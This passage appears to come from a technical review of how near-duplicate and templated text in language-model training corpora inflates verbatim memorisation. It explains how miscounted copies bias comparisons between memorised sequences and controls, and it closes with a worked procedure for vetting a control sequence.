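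When the limit is in tokens, some one-word changes also count as more edits than others. For example, replacing "Schwarzenegger" with a one-token name takes five edits in Pythia's tokens, so a search with a limit of four would miss a copy that differs only in that name.

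## Near-duplicates and templates in training text, and what they add to memorisation

Shilov and colleagues found that passages copied many times often have near-duplicates as well, sometimes thousands, and that a copy with a few changed words adds nearly as much to memorisation as an exact one. They tested both points first in 2024, with text from the Pile, and then in a larger study published in *Nature Communications* in January 2026.

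### Near-duplicates in the Pile

In the 2024 study, the researchers took 2,000 repeated 100-token sequences from the Pile, 100 from each of 20 buckets ranging from 32 to 1,024 exact copies. They then looked for near-duplicates with up to eight tokens replaced.

Almost 15% of the sequences had a near-duplicate with one token replaced, and almost 30% had one with four or fewer replaced. For 10% of the sequences, near-duplicates within four replacements outnumbered exact copies, so a tenth of the sequences with 32 exact copies had more than 64 copies when near-duplicates were included.

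The near-duplicates are so unevenly spread that multiplying every exact count by a constant wouldn't correct for them. Shilov and colleagues argue that near-duplicates also complicate earlier work on natural copies, such as that of Carlini and colleagues. If a passage with many exact copies also has many near-duplicates, some of the effect researchers attribute to the exact copies may come from the near-duplicates.

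The true numbers are probably higher, for several reasons:

- The search skipped sequences that occurred only once, so it missed any variant that appeared on a single web page or in a single code file.
- It allowed replacements but not insertions or deletions, so one extra word near the start was usually enough to hide a copy.
- The version of the Pile that they searched leaves out the copyrighted sources, about a fifth of the text.

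The percentages are of sequences rather than whole texts, so long repeated documents count for more. A 1,000-token licence contains 901 overlapping 100-token sequences, while a 100-token quotation contains one. The sample may also include rows of dashes and blank space, which the team filtered out in the later study.

We can infer little from the results about sequences with a single exact copy, because the lowest bucket started at 32. A sequence that occurs once could be a line from someone's blog with nothing like it elsewhere, or text from one of thousands of pages built from the same template. In the 2026 study, Shilov and colleagues say they wouldn't expect a randomly chosen sequence to have many near-duplicates, which seems right, but memorised sequences aren't chosen at random. If a model can reproduce a passage that apparently occurred only once, near-duplicates are an obvious possible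 explanation.

### How much a near-duplicate adds

The 2026 study expresses the effect of a near-duplicate as its exact duplicate equivalent, ρ. A value of 1 means that it adds as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and 0 means that it adds nothing. The researchers measured ρ like this:

1. They generated 200 sequences of 100 tokens with a language model and chose about half of them at random for training.
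2. They inserted ten versions of each chosen sequence into a public-domain book. One was the original, and the other nine were near-duplicates.
3. They took an existing model and trained it further on 100 such books, 8.8 million tokens in all, for one pass.
4. They measured how well the model's predictions distinguished the inserted sequences from those left out. The score is the chance that a random inserted sequence looks more familiar to the model than a random omitted one, so guessing gives 0.5.
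5. They repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies and found the number, ν, that gave the same score as the near-duplicates.

Since each set of ten includes the original, the formula leaves out one copy:

ρ = (ν − 1) / 9.

In one run with ten replaced tokens, the near-duplicates gave the same score as 6.36 exact copies, so ρ was 5.36/9, or about 0.60. In the main results, ρ at ten replacements ranged from 0.60 for Google's Gemma-2B to 0.65 for GPT-Neo 1.3B, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile. Two such near-duplicates therefore add more to memorisation than one exact copy does.

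| Replaced tokens out of 100 | ρ for GPT-Neo 1.3B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.08 |

Inserting random tokens lowered ρ less than might be expected. With one random token between each 20-token piece of the original, ρ was 0.83, and with ten random tokens it was 0.70. Reordering had a larger effect, and ρ fell to about 0.53 when the researchers shuffled pieces of the sequence so that 10% of token pairs were in the wrong order.

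Paraphrases had a weak effect. Shilov and colleagues asked three language models to reword the sequences, and ρ was 0.34 for GPT-4o's versions, 0.21 for Mistral-7B's and 0.13 for Llama-3-8B's. GPT-4o's versions kept the most original wording, averaging 29 of the original 4-grams, compared with 16 and 8 for the other two. The researchers conclude that memorisation depends mostly on shared wording rather than shared meaning.

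Shared wording isn't the only factor, though. Copies with 25 random replacements kept more of the original 4-grams than GPT-4o's paraphrases did (33 on average), but had a lower ρ (0.29). Random words may disrupt the surrounding text in a way that a fluent paraphrase doesn't. The result is still convenient for counting, because the near-duplicates that are easiest to find also add most to memorisation.

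The team repeated the test with 50 real sequences from the web corpus SlimPajama and their natural near-duplicates. ρ was 0.71 for copies within 10 edits, 0.67 for those at 21 to 30 edits and 0.32 for those at 41 to 50. The 0.67 is well above the 0.40 to 0.45 in the table for 20 to 25 replacements. One likely reason is that changes in real text tend to be close together, such as in a name or an address, which leaves longer stretches intact. In the synthetic tests, cutting tokens from one end of a sequence also lowered ρ less than removing the same number throughout it. But 50 sequences is a small sample, and GPT-Neo's original training data probably included some of these much-copied passages.

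### The effective count

With values of ρ, a researcher can combine exact copies and near-duplicates into an effective count:

effective count = c₀ + ρ₁c₁ + ρ₂c₂ + …

Here c₀ is the exact count, c₁ is the number of copies with one changed token, ρ₁ is the value of ρ for one changed token, and so on. Suppose a sequence of 100 tokens has two exact copies and 34 near-duplicates:

| Changed tokens | Copies | ρ | Contribution |
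|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Total | 36 | | 15.9 |

A study that called sequences with up to five exact copies rare would include this one, although its effective count is about 16.

The gap can be much larger for frequent sequences. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences from SlimPajama with about 1,000 exact copies each and estimated an average of about 4,000 near-duplicates per sequence within 14 edits. They put ρ between 0.6 and 1 in this range, which gives an effective count of 3,400 to 5,000. Within 50 edits, the average number of copies rose to over 25,000. Even at a ρ of 0.2, the 20,000 more distant copies would add another 4,000 to the effective count, so the count is hard to interpret without the cutoff.

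Sequences probably differ widely around these averages, as in the Pile, where most of the sample had no near-duplicate within four replacements. Less frequent sequences in SlimPajama also had many near-duplicates. For sequences with about 100 exact copies, counting near-duplicates within 8 edits doubled the average count, and counting those within 20 edits raised it tenfold.

SlimPajama has this many near-duplicates even though its creators removed near-identical documents, which cut the original corpus by about half. The Pythia team also deduplicated at the level of whole documents, so the "-deduped" models were probably trained on many near-duplicates too.

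The effective count is only a rough guide, because the experiments differ from ordinary training. The main tests used synthetic sequences and continued the training of finished models, most of them with about 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each sequence had one original and nine near-duplicates, all in the same book, whereas copies in the Pile can be billions of tokens apart, which gives the model more time to forget. Nobody has shown that 1,000 near-duplicates add up in the same way as nine, or that ρ is the same for sequences of 32 tokens.

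The score in these tests also measures familiarity, which is easier to achieve than recitation. Even with ten exact copies, GPT-Neo 1.3B completed only 4 of 100 sequences word for word from their first 50 tokens. When the researchers also scored how much of the wording the model got right, the versions with ten replaced tokens gave about 40% of the improvement that ten exact copies gave over a single copy. A difference between effective counts of 2 and 16 is therefore worth taking seriously, but not one between 5 and 6.

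### Templates and boilerplate

Many near-duplicates come from boilerplate, which is standard wording that people or programs reuse. A template is boilerplate with slots for details that change.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found that software licences were especially common among the passages an OLMo 2 model could recite. One of their examples is the Apache License notice at the top of a code file, which has slots for the year and the copyright holder. Its formatting also varies, because programmers write it as a comment and programming languages mark comments differently. In Java, each line often starts with an asterisk, while in Python it starts with a hash sign. A 32-token sequence that runs over two or three lines of the Java version therefore has no exact match in the Python version.

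Wikipedia has templates too. Shilov and colleagues found a series of articles on French communes (municipalities) that are almost identical apart from the name and a few facts. The phone lookup pages that Elazar and colleagues found in C4 follow the same pattern. Family history sites use templates for surnames. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's data, a page about the name Karri includes the phrase "grow your tree by exploring billions of historical records", which presumably appears on the pages for other names as well.

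A single slot can reduce an exact count from thousands to one. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, give examples from another surname site, HouseOfNames. (This is a different team from infini-gram's.) One page asks "What is the Irish McSweeney family crest and coat of arms?", and another asks the same about the English name Ragsdale. Suppose a corpus has 5,000 such pages, each for a different surname:

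| Search phrase | Exact count |
|---|---|
| What is the Irish McSweeney family crest and coat of arms? | 1 |
| McSweeney family crest and coat of arms | 1 |
| family crest and coat of arms? When did the | 5,000 |

When pages share a template but each has a different surname, any search phrase that includes the surname matches only one page. If the longest stretch of the template without a slot for such details is 20 tokens, every sequence of 21 tokens or more includes a slot, and its exact count includes only copies with the same details. In the Pile, a sentence unique to one commune's Wikipedia article would have a count of about three because Wikipedia is deliberately repeated, but far more articles use the same wording with different details.

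A search for near-duplicates also fails if the slot is longer than the number of edits it allows, as a postal address often is. Counting the fixed parts avoids this problem, because the length of the slot doesn't matter:

1. Move a window of about eight tokens along the sequence and count each stretch. Counts are high in the fixed parts and drop sharply where the window reaches a slot.
2. Mark the fixed parts, leaving out a token or two next to each slot, since the tokeniser may join them to the text in the slot.
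3. Look up the longest fixed part and read the text around each match.
4. Keep a match if the other fixed parts appear in the right order, with no more than a chosen number of tokens between them.

The template's count is the number of matches that pass. The count of the rarest fixed part sets an upper limit, which can be found before reading any matches. For a very common template, checking a random sample of matches is enough to estimate the count. If the longest part has 50,000 matches and 180 of 200 sampled matches pass, the template has about 45,000 copies.

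A template's fixed part can be too short to identify it. "When did the" occurs in all kinds of text, so its count can't be used to estimate the number of surname pages. A template made up only of short phrases between slots may have no part distinctive enough to look up. In that case, the researcher has to search for two phrases close together, which infini-gram allows.

### Removing every exact copy

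If near-duplicates are enough for a model to learn a passage, a model trained without exact copies of certain passages should still be able to recite some of them. To test this, Liu and colleagues first trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly, which it did for 151,598 sequences. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text.

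The new model still completed 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. The figure was between 40% and 48% for models with 0.3 to 2.8 billion parameters. The 1.6-billion-parameter model came within five edits of the original text for 54% of the sequences, and within ten edits for 61%.

The researchers also tried stricter filters, which deleted a passage if it had even a short run of tokens in common with one of the sequences. They repeated the experiment with sequences of 100 tokens, half of them as the prompt:

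| Passages deleted before retraining | Completed, 50-token sequences | Completed, 100-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 40.1% | 43.4% |
| Any with 50 tokens in common | same as exact copies | 14.2% |
| Any with 20 tokens in common | 8.0% | 2.2% |
| Any with 10 tokens in common | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Any with 5 tokens in common | 1.1% | not tested |

The steep drop suggests that most of the remaining completions depended on passages that shared long stretches of wording. For the 100-token sequences, removing passages with 50 tokens in common eliminated about two thirds of these completions. Some of the drop under the strictest filters may come from losing unrelated text, because a filter for five-token matches also deletes passages that happen to contain a common phrase.

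Liu and colleagues searched the original training text for near-duplicates of six sequences that models still completed, two from each of three filters. They found passages within 20 edits of all six. One sequence came from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, and another document quoted the same sentence with a small "s" in "State". Another was an essay-writing service's advertisement with a slot for the essay topic. Six sequences are too few to show how many completions near-duplicates account for, and 20 edits is a loose limit for a 50-token sequence. But most of the 20 random examples printed in the paper for the exact filter are also recognisable web templates.

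The examples show how a template can help a model complete text it has never processed. In one, the prompt contains a citation of a study guide to *Romeo and Juliet*, with the dates "28 July 2016" and "16 Jan. 2019". The model then repeats the citation in another style, with the dates written as "2016, July 28" and "January 16, 2019". It could have learned the wording from citations of other books and copied the details from the prompt. The model couldn't complete a phone number this way if the number weren't in the prompt. Thousands of pages with other numbers would teach it the surrounding words, but it could learn that number only from text that contains it.

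The completions that passed the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as the alphabet, a multiplication table or a list of numbered headings. A model can continue these without having memorised the passage or a near-duplicate. The 40% figure therefore includes both recitation learned from near-duplicates and ordinary prediction, though simple patterns probably account for little of it, since few completions passed the strictest filter.

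Chance also affects whether a model recites a particular passage, even when the training text is the same. The team repeated the training with the exact filter five times. Each model completed 40% to 44% of the sequences, but only 23% were completed by all five.

Bordt and Pawelczyk found an even higher rate with a larger model. They took 1,000 sequences of 50 tokens that OLMo-2-1B could complete from the first 25, and replaced every training block that contained one of them with other text. They then trained a new model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. It still completed 74.4% of the sequences word for word. The run included nine other experiments, but the researchers checked that none of them put the removed sequences back.

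The higher rate may be due to the training text, which was about six times as large as Liu and colleagues' and so had more room for near-duplicates. The licence notices that the model had memorised also come in many slightly different versions. The removed sequences were very common too. The replacements changed 1.1 billion tokens, and OLMo 2 trains on blocks of 4,096 tokens, so the researchers replaced about 270,000 blocks, or roughly 270 for each sequence.

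A rate measured on such common text can't be applied to memorised sequences with a low exact count. Some of those sequences may have no near-duplicates. But a model that can recite a passage with an exact count of zero could also have learned a passage with a count of 1 mainly from altered copies. This possibility applies to the apparently rare memorised sequences examined in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024).

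## How miscounted sequences distort comparisons with controls

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts examined by hand the rarest sequences that a Pythia model could recite. They concluded that the model had probably not learned any of them from a single copy. Some had near-duplicates that the count missed, and others were predictable enough for the model to complete without having seen them. Both kinds distort comparisons between memorised sequences and controls with the same exact-match count. Uncounted copies can make the two groups differ widely in exposure, and predictable sequences aren't really memorised.

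### What apparently rare memorised sequences turn out to be

Huang and colleagues drew a million random sequences from the deduplicated Pile and tested them on the "-deduped" Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. For about 9,000 of them, the model could reproduce at least 32 tokens in a row from a prompt of 32 tokens or fewer. They kept 2,500 of these memorised sequences and 2,500 of the rest. Indexing the whole corpus seemed impractical, so they took a run of 16 tokens from each sequence and counted its matches in about a tenth of the training text.

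By this count, 94% of the memorised sequences occurred at least once per five million blocks of 2,048 tokens. The researchers sorted the other 6%, about 150 sequences, into four types:

| Type | Share | Example | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Java code that repeats a name given in the prompt | Uncounted copies of the fixed wording, with the details copied from the prompt |
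| Variation | 21% | Psalm verses with the verse numbers in the text | Uncounted near-duplicates |
| Induction | 17% | A list of numbered font files | Continuing a pattern |
| Composition | 8% | Medical abbreviations, each followed by its full name | Combining familiar pieces |

They don't say how many sequences fall under each explanation, so the last column is inferred from their descriptions. If it's right, uncounted copies helped with between 21% and 75% of the sequences.

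"Rare" is defined fairly loosely here. One in five million is about two matches in the sample, or 20 in the whole deduplicated corpus. A sequence with exactly 20 copies would appear fewer than twice in such a sample 38% of the time, so the percentages describe sequences with up to about 20 exact copies, not only those with one. The researchers also checked their printed examples with infini-gram, which found one or two copies of each.

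A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog describes a test of one of these examples. The prompt gives the full name of a liver enzyme, followed by an older abbreviation for it. The model spells out the abbreviation and then does the same for a second enzyme. The passage occurs once in the Pile, but a snapshot of the model saved before training reached that passage produced the same words, so the model didn't need the counted copy to produce them.

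Testing an earlier snapshot of the model can't show whether it predicted a passage or learned it from uncounted copies, because it may already have processed other versions of the passage. If the earlier snapshot can't complete the passage and a later one can, the model may have learned it from the counted copy or from near-duplicates that came up in between, or it may have improved generally.

Ordinary prediction also helps a model reproduce text that it really has memorised. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues inserted new passages into the training data of a small Pythia model and trained a second model without them. The second model correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the first had reproduced.

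The researchers didn't sort any non-memorised sequences with low counts, so we can't tell from their percentages how much more common hidden copies are among memorised sequences than among possible controls. A matched study needs that comparison.

### Whether one exposure can be enough

Huang and colleagues also tested single exposures directly. They collected text published after the Pile's cutoff date and checked that it shared no more than 50 consecutive characters with the Pile. They then put each of 16 passages into one batch of training data for Pythia models that had reached step 80,000. Training continued for 200 steps. Every ten steps, they prompted the model with pieces of the passage and recorded the longest stretch it continued correctly.

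With 128 sequences in each batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced an average of 12 tokens at its peak, between 25 and 100 steps after the exposure. With the passages' tokens shuffled, it reproduced five. Smaller batches gave longer continuations, so 12 tokens isn't a general limit. But Pythia's original training used batches with 73 times as much text and about half the learning rate, so a single passage had much less influence on the model. An ordinary passage is therefore very unlikely to become 32-extractable after one exposure.

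It could still happen to unusual passages. If one in a hundred new passages were memorable enough, a test of 16 passages would have only a 15% chance of including at least one.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, report that many sequences stay in a model's memory after one encounter. (They are not the Duan and colleagues who built a filter of the Pile.) They gave Pythia-1B the first 32 tokens of a sequence and measured the Levenshtein distance between the 64 tokens it generated next and the true ones. Some sequences seemed forgotten at one snapshot but came back at a later one, apparently without another exposure.

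Their claim depends on how they counted exposures. They treated a training example as a repeat if it shared a run of at least 30 tokens with the 64-token continuation. This test catches a copy with one changed token, because at least 32 unchanged tokens remain on one side of the change, but it can miss a copy with two well-spaced changes. They also searched only the part of training they were studying, and their snapshots ran from step 10,000 to step 43,000. If the search began at step 10,000, it left out the 21 billion tokens the model had already processed.

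The two examples in their main table both look like templates. One is a bot's reply in an Ubuntu support channel, which tells a user in Spanish where to find help. The bot presumably sent it to many people. Some of the model's attempts include an instruction to type a "/join" command. That instruction isn't in the supposedly unique copy, so the model had probably learned from other versions of the message. The other example is a blog disclaimer that advises readers to check product claims with the manufacturer, with the name of the site filled in.

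The researchers tried to exclude trivial text by keeping only sequences that a compression program could barely shorten. This removes rows of numbers and repeated phrases but not templates, because a template repeats across documents rather than within one.

Duan and colleagues also tried to recover forgotten sequences by making 200 copies of the model, each with small random changes to its parameters, and keeping the best output. This worked for sequences that the model recited at a later snapshot, but not for sequences that it never recited or hadn't yet processed. They conclude that the model had stored the recovered sequences all along. However, they chose the first group because the model later recited its sequences, which favours text with uncounted copies. The comparison groups weren't chosen this way. A model that has learned several versions of a chat bot's message may need only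 a small change to produce the right one.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Huang and colleagues measured what happens to a typical new passage, while Duan and colleagues looked for exceptions among millions of sequences. Such exceptions may exist, but a count that misses copies with two changes in 64 tokens is not enough to show that they do.

### How selection creates a gap between matched groups

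Even if few sequences have hidden copies, selecting memorised sequences can concentrate those few in one group. In a hypothetical example, a researcher has 100,000 sequences, each with an exact count of one. Of these, 2% have 200 hidden copies each. The model has memorised 30% of the sequences with hidden copies and 0.1% of the others.

| | With hidden copies | Without | Share with hidden copies |
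|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 600 | 98 | 86% |
| Not memorised | 1,400 | 97,902 | 1.4% |
| All | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |

Most of the memorised sequences have 201 copies, while nearly all the controls have one. An exact search finds only one copy of every sequence in both groups, so the groups look perfectly matched.

The geometric mean suits this comparison because memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies. For each group, it equals 201 raised to the share of its sequences with hidden copies. This gives 95 copies for the memorised group and 1.08 for the controls, or about 89 times as many. If each hidden copy is a near-duplicate that adds 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, the ratio is still about 62.

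The gap depends on the assumptions, but it stays large under milder ones:

| Sequences with hidden copies | Memorised, with hidden copies | Memorised, without | Gap in copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 0.1% | 89-fold |
| 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 13-fold |
| 0.2% | 30% | 0.1% | 7-fold |
| 2% | 30% | 1% | 7-fold |

A larger sample doesn't correct the distortion from miscounted sequences. With 10,000 sequences in each group instead of 100, the gap between the groups would be the same, and the researcher would be more confident in the wrong result.

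To see the effect on a study's conclusion, suppose that an internal measurement of the model changes by b for every tenfold increase in copies, and that reciting a sequence changes it by a further r. Then

observed difference = r + b × (average log₁₀ copies of the memorised group − average log₁₀ copies of the controls).

In the example, the two averages differ by 1.95. If b is 1 and r is zero, the researcher observes a difference of 1.95 and may attribute it to recitation, although it comes entirely from copies. A program that only detected hidden copies would also seem good at detecting memorisation. With equal numbers of memorised and control sequences, it would classify 92% of them correctly.

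Hidden copies can also be more common among the controls. Suppose that r and b are both 1, so recitation has an effect. Each memorised sequence has one copy, while half the controls have one and the other half have 100. The average log₁₀ count is then 1 for the controls and 0 for the memorised group. The observed difference is 1 − 1 = 0, so the comparison misses the real effect.

Templates can produce this situation. If the text the model must complete includes a phone number, the sequence will probably fail the memorisation test and become a possible control. If the number is in the prompt instead, the sequence may join the memorised group. A researcher can also cause this by removing templates from the memorised group without checking the controls, or by choosing controls that are as predictable to the model as the memorised text.

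When a measurement falls as copies increase, b is negative and the errors reverse direction. Hidden copies then mask a real increase if they are in the memorised group and exaggerate it if they are among the controls.

### How published studies chose their groups

The threshold of five copies comes from *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, in which USVSN Sai Prashanth and colleagues divided Pythia's memorised sequences into three types. Recitation covers sequences with at least six copies. Reconstruction covers repeating text and number series, such as a list of page numbers. They call everything else recollection. The 12-billion-parameter model had about 250,000 recollected sequences, or 13% of all those it had memorised. (The paper prints 11.34%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

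They chose six copies because the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, differed most between memorised and non-memorised sequences at that count. Thresholds of more than one and more than ten copies generally worked no better for predicting memorisation.

Prashanth and colleagues counted exact copies of the 32 tokens the model must produce. This count includes copies with a different opening but misses any copy with a change in those 32 tokens. Their definition of reconstruction also leaves out most templates. Their recollected examples include a series of nearly identical functions named mode_custom_5, mode_custom_6 and so on, and a verse from the Gospel of Luke with a count of 4. The verse is well known and almost certainly appears in the Pile more often than that, in other translations or with different verse numbers.

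The researchers noticed that much of this text ought to be common. They considered whether the same wording might occur elsewhere in different tokens, and rejected the idea because rare sequences with many close textual matches were no more likely to be memorised. But they compared only the prompts. A prompt with many different continuations is harder to complete correctly. This could cancel out the benefit of near-duplicates whose continuations do match, so the test doesn't rule out hidden copies.

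The controls were a random 3% of the Pile, and a regression accounted for exact copies, token frequencies, compressibility and other features. Extra copies made memorisation more likely for sequences with five or fewer copies, but had almost no effect above that. Carlini and colleagues instead found that memorisation increased steadily up to hundreds of copies. The regression may explain the conflict, because it fits a straight line to counts that run into the thousands and could easily miss an effect that grows each time the count doubles.

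Eichin and colleagues used the same threshold and sampled 32 sequences for each of four groups:

| | Up to five copies | More than five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Recollected | Recited |
| Not memorised | Control | Control-duplicated |

The appendix gives five copies or fewer for both control groups, which is presumably a misprint. All the sequences have 64 tokens, and a filter removed text with code characters, many digits, many capitals or repeated phrases. The design therefore controls for length and some kinds of predictable text, but not for near-duplicates. It controls only roughly for exact count, because the "more than five" groups have no upper limit, so the recited sequences may well have more exact copies than their controls.

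One of their results suggests that the recollected sequences had an advantage besides their counted copies. By step 1,000, when the model had processed only about 1% of the deduplicated Pile, its loss (how improbable it finds the correct tokens) was already lower for recollected sequences than for the controls. A sequence with five randomly placed copies had at most a 5% chance of having appeared by then, so the model had probably seen no more than one or two of the 32. The early difference must come mainly from uncounted copies or from easier wording, such as a lack of rare words.

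The timing of the controls may add to the difference later in training. Eichin and colleagues took them from the end of the training data, which by their account only the last snapshot had processed. A control with one copy therefore had zero exposure at every earlier snapshot, whereas many of the recollected sequences had appeared by the halfway point.

The two control groups provide a useful check. The researchers measured how closely the update from training on a sequence points in the direction that makes the model better at predicting it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for both control groups. If copies alone raised the score, the duplicated controls should have scored higher than the rare ones. They didn't, which suggests that b is small for this measurement. The check is weaker if most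 of the duplicated controls have only slightly more than five copies, since such a small difference in copies would have little effect on the score whether or not b is small.

Undetected copies would be a bigger problem for their main explanation. They propose that recollected sequences need little repetition because later training hardly disturbs what the model has learned about them. If many of these sequences have hundreds of near-duplicates, the model was trained on nearly the same text hundreds of times.

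In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), Niklas Stoehr and colleagues compared paragraphs that a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model had memorised with paragraphs it had not. According to Huang and colleagues, the model has to produce 50 tokens from a 50-token prompt, so paragraph length is constant. But dividing paragraphs by whether the model recites them does not equalise their number of copies, exact or hidden. A difference in which parts of the model are most active could therefore reflect frequency as well as recitation.

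Changing the model gives better evidence than comparing memorised sequences with controls. Eichin and colleagues set a tiny fraction of Pythia-1B's parameters to zero and found that the model stopped reciting nearly all the memorised sequences, while its predictions on the controls changed little. Copies that the count missed can't explain why it stopped, but they still limit the conclusion, because the parameters might store frequently repeated wording in general rather than rare sequences that the model saw a few times.

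### Invented controls

Some studies create controls by changing a word in a sentence from the training data. Nik Khah did this with twelve famous lines, replacing a word in each with a near-synonym, then searched for the results in the training data of the OLMo-2 models. Two of the twelve altered lines were real variants that someone had already written. With so few examples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%. The search found only exact matches, so it may have missed other variants.

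Nik Khah left those two out and tested whether the loss of OLMo-2 1B could separate the famous lines from the ten remaining edits. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a random famous line has a lower loss than a random control, so guessing gives 0.5. A second test used twelve sentences of modern prose written for the study:

| Sentences | Median loss per token | Equivalent probability per token | AUC against the famous lines |
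|---|---|---|---|
| Famous lines | 1.90 | 15% | |
| Edited famous lines | 2.69 | 7% | 0.83 |
| Newly written prose | 3.57 | 3% | 0.94 |

Replacing the edited lines with new sentences as controls raised the score from 0.83 to 0.94, with the same famous lines. Nik Khah gives two possible reasons: the new sentences are in a plainer, more modern style, and the edited lines keep nearly all the wording of the originals. Because the famous lines have a median of about 1,200 copies, each edited line probably has hundreds of near-duplicates despite an exact count of zero. The difference between the two scores is uncertain, because their 95% intervals overlap (0.65 to 0.98 and 0.85 to 1.00). With the 13-billion-parameter model, both scores were a perfect 1.

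Editing a word also makes a sentence less natural. In a larger set of sentences from the middle of novels, the original had a lower loss than its edit in at least 92% of pairs. For the two smaller models, the difference in loss was about the same whether the original had one copy or hundreds. The difference came mostly from the author's better choice of word, so a study that used such edits as controls could mistake the effect of better wording for memorization.

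The study's other main result seems to offer some reassurance about miscounting. For sentences from the novels, loss was a poor guide to whether a sentence had been in the training data, and more copies didn't improve it:

| Exact copies | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.57 |

Only the famous lines, most of them with around a thousand copies or more, gave a high score. Nik Khah also ran 747 sentences through an OLMo-2 model and a Pythia model of similar size, so that each sentence served as its own control. If copies matter, the model whose training data contained more copies of a sentence should have a relatively lower loss on it. Among sentences from the same book, this relationship was very weak, with a rank correlation of −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for those with about 13 billion (−1 would be perfect). Copies therefore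 explained less than 1% of the variation.

If loss hardly changes between one copy and 1,000, an 89-fold gap in copies may be harmless in a study that measures only the average loss of ordinary sentences in models of this size. The gap could still matter for recitation, which rose steadily over almost exactly this range in Carlini and colleagues' tests. Duan and colleagues also found that Pythia's continuations came closer to the original as the logarithm of the number of repeats increased. Studies select their memorised group by recitation, so hidden copies affect which sequences enter it even if they barely affect average loss.

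Hidden copies may also have made the relationship in the novels look weaker than it is. Sentences from the middle of the same book should appear in mostly the same complete copies of it. When their exact counts differ, formatting that varies between editions is probably part of the reason. A sentence with five exact copies could then have nearly the same exposure as one with 50, and their losses would differ little. The two-model test is especially vulnerable to this because it compares sentences only within each book.

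For OLMo-2 13B, the largest model, the gap between originals and edits grew from 0.33 for sentences with one to nine copies to 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, although the intervals overlap. When Nik Khah added the famous lines, the gap rose with the number of copies for this model but not for the two smaller ones. The range in which copies have no visible effect on loss may therefore be narrower for larger models.

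## How to check a candidate control sequence

Suppose a researcher is studying rare sequences that a standard Pythia model recites, and needs control sequences with no more than five copies. One candidate is a notice from a library's website:

"The Ashby Public Library will close on Friday for staff training, and anyone with books due that day can return them to the front desk the next morning without a late fee."

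The notice and all its counts are fictional. For simplicity, each word is one token and punctuation doesn't count, so the notice has 32 tokens.

### The search, step by step

The queries that need the least compute come first, so the researcher can stop as soon as a candidate fails. This candidate fails at step 3, but the later steps show how many copies the exact count missed.

1. Confirm that the index matches the model's corpus. The total number of tokens should be that of the standard Pile, and a phrase known to be there should have matches. The candidate comes from a training block, so it should have at least one match too. If it has none, and the search itself is working, it probably runs across two documents and is unsuitable.
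2. Count the full sequence. More than five matches exclude it. The notice has 2.
3. Count shorter windows and plot the results. The notice's four windows of eight words have counts of 4, 150, 630 and 655. A jump like this is only a warning, because eight common words can recur in unrelated text. More than five matches for half the sequence exclude it. The second half of the notice, from "that day" to "late fee", has 625. This rule will reject some good candidates, but non-memorised sequences are plentiful.
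4. Try formatting variants. A notice at the start of a line has no space in front of it, and searching for that version finds 1 more copy. The total is now 3, and more than five would exclude the candidate.
5. Look up blocks and measure distances. With only 32 tokens, a limit of two edits is practical, which takes three blocks. They have counts of 3, 160 and 640. Checking every match finds 94 near-duplicates besides the three copies from step 4, mostly notices from other libraries or for other days. The total is 97, and again more than five exclude the candidate.
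6. Mask the slots and count the fixed wording. Here the slots are the library's name, the day and the reason for closing. "Public Library will close on" occurs within 20 tokens of the ending, "anyone with books due" to "late fee", in 590 places. More than five exclude the candidate, unless step 7 shows that most are false matches.
7. Read a random sample of the matching documents. Of 60 matches, 57 are closure notices with the same wording in the same order, so the template has about 560 copies. Reading can also exclude a candidate with low counts, if the text clearly comes from a form or a program whose other output may differ too much for the search to find.

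An exact search would have accepted this notice as a rare control with two copies.

A count of zero can be misleading if the text comes from a much-reprinted book. Nik Khah's controls included 13 sentences from the middle of novels that had no exact match in the OLMo-2 training corpus, although the corpus certainly contained the novels. OLMo-2 1B predicted these sentences better than sentences with known copies, with a median loss per token of 3.64 against 4.23. Without them, the AUC for telling the known sentences from the controls rose from 0.60 to 0.63. So few sentences may happen to be easy to predict, but it is at least as likely that the corpus contained them in reprints whose formatting prevented an exact match.

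### How loose the near-duplicate limit should be

A control can pass a common deduplication filter and still have near-duplicates that affect the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues showed this with news articles in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026). They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on many different selections of articles and used its loss on an article to judge whether that article had been in the training data. They set the threshold so that 1% of absent articles would be wrongly classified as present if the training data contained nothing similar. When the training data contained a near-duplicate of the absent article, 99.7% were wrongly classified as present.

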